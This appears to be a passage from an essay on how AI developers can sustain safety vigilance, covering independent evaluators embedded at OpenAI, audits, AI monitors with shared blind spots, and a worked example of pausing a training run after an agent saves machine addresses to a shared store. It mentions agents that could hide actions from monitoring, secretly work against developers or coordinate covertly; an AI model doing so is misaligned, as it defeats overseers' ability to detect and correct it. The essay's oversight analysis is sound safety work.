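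Giving several reviewers a veto is valuable if they judge independently. If each of three reviewers has a 70 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them will find it. But if two of them skim the document because they trust the third, the chance falls back to 70 per cent. The doctors in Nottingham relied on each other in a similar way, each assuming that the other knew more.

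AI safety cases will also go out of date faster than the Nimrod's did. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had planned to release its successor in October. People who write a new safety case every few weeks will be tempted to copy the last one and change the model's name. A reviewer could ask them to mark every assumption they had retested, and could treat the rest as unsupported.

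### Embedded evaluators and audits

The best evidence on outside scrutiny comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and her colleagues gave some factories auditors who were chosen at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

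*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors get deep access to an AI company's private information and examine how the whole company makes decisions about safety, since a test of one model can miss a risk that comes from how people use it. An audit's findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. The paper describes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice in AI at the lowest. Several of the researchers who wrote it work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from more audits, but the paper also warns that audits could turn into box-ticking.

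In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first four agreements. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives their terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI decides which staff it can interview freely |
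| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | It covers one large training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects, but none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has too much say over what the evaluators see. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's Slack messages. This makes wariness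 harder to assess, because staff are likely to mention something odd to a colleague before they write a report about it.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and says it expects to extend the arrangements. Some terms do protect Apollo's independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can publicly report the refusal.

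Even limited access can help outside evaluators find weaknesses. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

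Outside inspectors can lose their wariness too. They come to like the people they inspect, and they need the company's goodwill for the next visit. America's nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at every plant, limits how long each can stay at one site. AI developers' outside evaluators have the opposite problem for now, since they will leave before seeing many quiet months.

A law is harder for developers to drop than a voluntary pledge. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and OpenAI has asked for a similar national framework that would override state laws on the same risks. Under that framework, as thezvi describes it in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a federal agency would have to test the most capable models and could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If the agency found something alarming, it would depend on public pressure or companies' willingness to listen.

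### What makes wariness harder for AI developers?

In 2023 Raymond Arnold, who helps run an online forum where people discuss the dangers of AI, argued that careful development would be hard for organizational reasons, even if the technical plan was sound. The plan was to build AI in steps, use each model to help make the next one safe, and stop if the next one looked dangerous. Arnold thought this would work only if everyone with any power in the company saw being ready to stop as a main part of their job.

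Arnold expected several obstacles. Employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways round the rules. Managers find it awkward to tell people to stop work when they have no other work to give them. Researchers who resent a pause can leave for a less careful competitor and take their knowledge with them. Changing a culture is also slow, and he mentioned an American hospital group that had spent eight years reducing its serious errors. He concluded that safety had to be among a company's top three priorities, because a company would drop it if it ranked seventh.

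Some of this now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause important work in 2026, and OpenAI found security and safety work for some of the people affected. But the pauses they have described as finished lasted weeks, and Arnold was asking whether a company could stop for as long as necessary. He was right that it would be hard to notice when to stop, since OpenAI missed warnings for six weeks. He also seems to have expected humans, rather than AI systems, to get round the rules.

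The speed of AI development makes wariness harder to sustain. A chemical plant's crew can spend decades learning how the plant behaves, while AI staff may have a month or two with a model before the next one replaces it. A company that wants to learn from experience should probably put more effort into studying its monitors, sandboxes and procedures, because knowledge about them lasts longer than knowledge about any particular model.

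Competition is the other obvious difficulty, since most of these practices take time or computing power. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems beyond agreed levels of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI suggested defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

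A company sacrifices little by asking for rules that do not yet exist, even compulsory ones, as OpenAI's Lehane (2026) did in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. It sacrifices more by delaying its own work, as Anthropic did when it put off the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic says the delay was independent of any safety incident. If that is right, the delay is better evidence of wariness than a pause after an accident.

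Unlike earlier industries, AI developers can also use AI monitors, which can read the millionth transcript as carefully as the first. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. But people still decide how suspicious an action must be before the monitor raises an alert, and after months of false alerts they may become less wary and raise the threshold.

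Monitors may also share blind spots with the models they watch, particularly if one company trained both on similar data. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness, both miss about 5 per cent, and adding a third monitor with the same weakness will hardly help. A developer can reduce the problem by using different kinds of monitors, such as a simple rule that reports any internet connection regardless of the agent's explanation.

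People who rely on AI to investigate AI have found other weaknesses. When METR and Redwood studied the attack on Hugging Face, they had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### One odd alert after six quiet months

Suppose a developer has gone six months without a serious incident. Its monitors then flag an agent for saving a list of other machines' addresses in a shared store during a training run. The agent was allowed to use the store, and the list could be left over from an ordinary test.

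At a company with none of these practices, an engineer sees the alert near the end of an eight-hour shift. It is her sixtieth that day, and none has mattered since spring. The run is due to finish on Friday, and several teams are waiting for it. She looks at the action for two minutes, sees that the agent had permission, and closes the alert. If this was a mistake, probably no one will ever notice. If other agents start using the list a week later, a different engineer will see a different alert, with nothing to connect it to the first.

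At a company with these practices, she is an hour into a two-hour shift and this is her fourth alert. Last week she correctly stopped a run over something similar, which turned out to be planted, so she knows such things can be real. She has 30 minutes to show this one is harmless. She opens the run's safety case and finds the assumption that agents cannot pass information to one another. The list suggests that they can, whatever this agent was trying to do. She calls a colleague who described agents cooperating through a shared store at a premortem in the spring. He can't explain the list either, so she pauses the run.

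Was that the right decision? Say that a day's pause costs $200,000, that a serious incident would cost $50 million, and that pausing would prevent half of such incidents. By the cost threshold for precautions, she should pause if the chance of a serious problem is above 0.8 per cent. Suppose that six months ago she would have put that chance at 1 in 1,000, and that an alert like this is 50 times as likely if there is a problem as if there isn't. The answer then depends on how much the quiet months are worth:

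| Chance that a problem would have shown up in the six months | Chance of a serious problem after the alert |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

She could reasonably let the run continue if the monitors are good enough to have found nearly any problem, because the quiet months would then be strong evidence that nothing is wrong. If the monitors are mediocre, the quiet months barely matter and she should pause. She can judge how good the monitors are by how well they detect the planted signals. Without such tests, a company can't know how much a lack of alerts should reassure it.

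If the developer switched to a new model three weeks ago, most of the six months involved a different system, and the top row is closer to her situation.

Even in the top row, she will find nothing serious in about 19 cases out of 20. On Friday she may have to tell several teams that they lost a day to a badly written test. Her managers could ask her to use more judgement next time. If they thank her instead, as the officers of the Carl Vinson thanked the seaman who reported his lost tool, the next engineer with an odd alert will find it easier to pause.
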